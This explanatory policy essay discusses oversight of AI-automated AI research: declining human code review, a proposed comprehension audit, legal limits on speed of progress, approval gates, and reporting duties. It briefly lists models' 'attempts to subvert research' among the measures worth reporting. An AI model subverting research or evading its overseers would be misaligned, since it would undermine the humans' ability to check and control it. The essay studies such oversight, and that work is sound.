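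This fits the claim that reviewers are struggling to keep up, but doesn't prove it. Reviewers might comment less because the code is wordier or has fewer obvious mistakes. The comment rate also fell steeply for changes that showed no sign of AI use, although the study could not detect every case. The share of changes that got any human review was much steadier, staying at around 80% for changes without detected AI use. It was somewhat lower for AI-assisted changes, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that submit changes in bulk by automation, however, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

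Open-source projects also differ from the leading laboratories, for which the only evidence is scattered statements. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment which found that developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier laboratory. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over about three months and require roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. One aim is for two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time. If they can't, a law could hardly make a release depend on their verdict. If the pilot found no gaps in staff understanding, it could not show whether there were none or the audits had missed them.

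The audit tests whether staff understand the work, which the other measures leave out. If the first company in the calculation skipped its checks for long, its staff would lose the ability to answer the audit's questions. A pass would not show that the work is safe, because people can understand a system thoroughly and still misjudge what it will do.

### Should a law fix the limit?

The main argument for a fixed legal limit is that it would treat companies alike. That would address Gallagher's worry that companies will drift towards weak promises, because a company would gain nothing by promising less. Customers and regulators could also compare companies directly. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

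Some proposals would regulate things that are easier to measure than progress. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research and requiring a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A regulator can check a 60-day delay from access logs, without estimating how fast the research would have gone otherwise.

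Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants were sceptical about defining effective red lines for it. One objected that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the underlying worry about an intelligence explosion. Anthropic similarly says in its safety policy that it can't yet specify the right tests and safeguards in detail.

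Poor measurements would also cause trouble in court. Suppose a law forbids a company to more than double its rate of progress without a licence, and the evidence is METR's estimate of 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. Neither the state nor the company could prove whether the company had gone over the limit, so whichever had the burden of proof would lose. The legislature would in effect decide the case when it assigned that burden.

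A limit that applies too early could stop useful work, including safety research that depends on AI, while one that applies too late may come after a company has trained its next model. A limit on one model may also do little to slow the research. When OpenAI restricted work with Astra in August, the computing power it used on such models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving to other models.

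A regulator could instead set the limits and revise them as measurement improves. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the comprehension audit proposal, and Jack Clark of Anthropic want governments to license private regulators that would verify developers' compliance. This would be faster than amending a statute, though the regulators would need staff who can keep up with the companies and don't depend on them for income.

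On the present evidence, the case against a fixed limit on the speed of progress is stronger than the case for one, but it is weaker against limits on specific actions. A law could, for instance, forbid models to start a training run above a certain size without a named person's approval. Chan and colleagues' proposed lists of what models may do without approval would provide much of the information needed to enforce such a law. Approval can become a formality, but a comprehension audit could test whether the person knew what they were approving.

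### Reporting without a limit

A law could also require companies to report how far they have automated research, without the law setting a maximum. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. The measures they consider most promising are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by models to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. None of these requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

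OpenAI goes further in one respect, arguing that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. That would let outsiders examine the figures, but companies would probably report less detail than they would to a regulator in confidence.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would not create such a duty because federal testing would stay voluntary. The office of Representative Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, says it would create no new regulatory mandates, according to MeriTalk.

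A reporting duty would work much better with common definitions. If one company reports that AI leads 26% of its research and another reports 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, a regulator can't tell which has automated more. The law, or an agency acting under it, could specify a scale, a list of tasks and what counts as human review, and require every company to keep using them for several years. Even an imperfect measure would then show change. If the share of training code that no person had read rose from 10% to 40% in six months, the regulator would have good reason to ask why, without first deciding whether 40% was too much.
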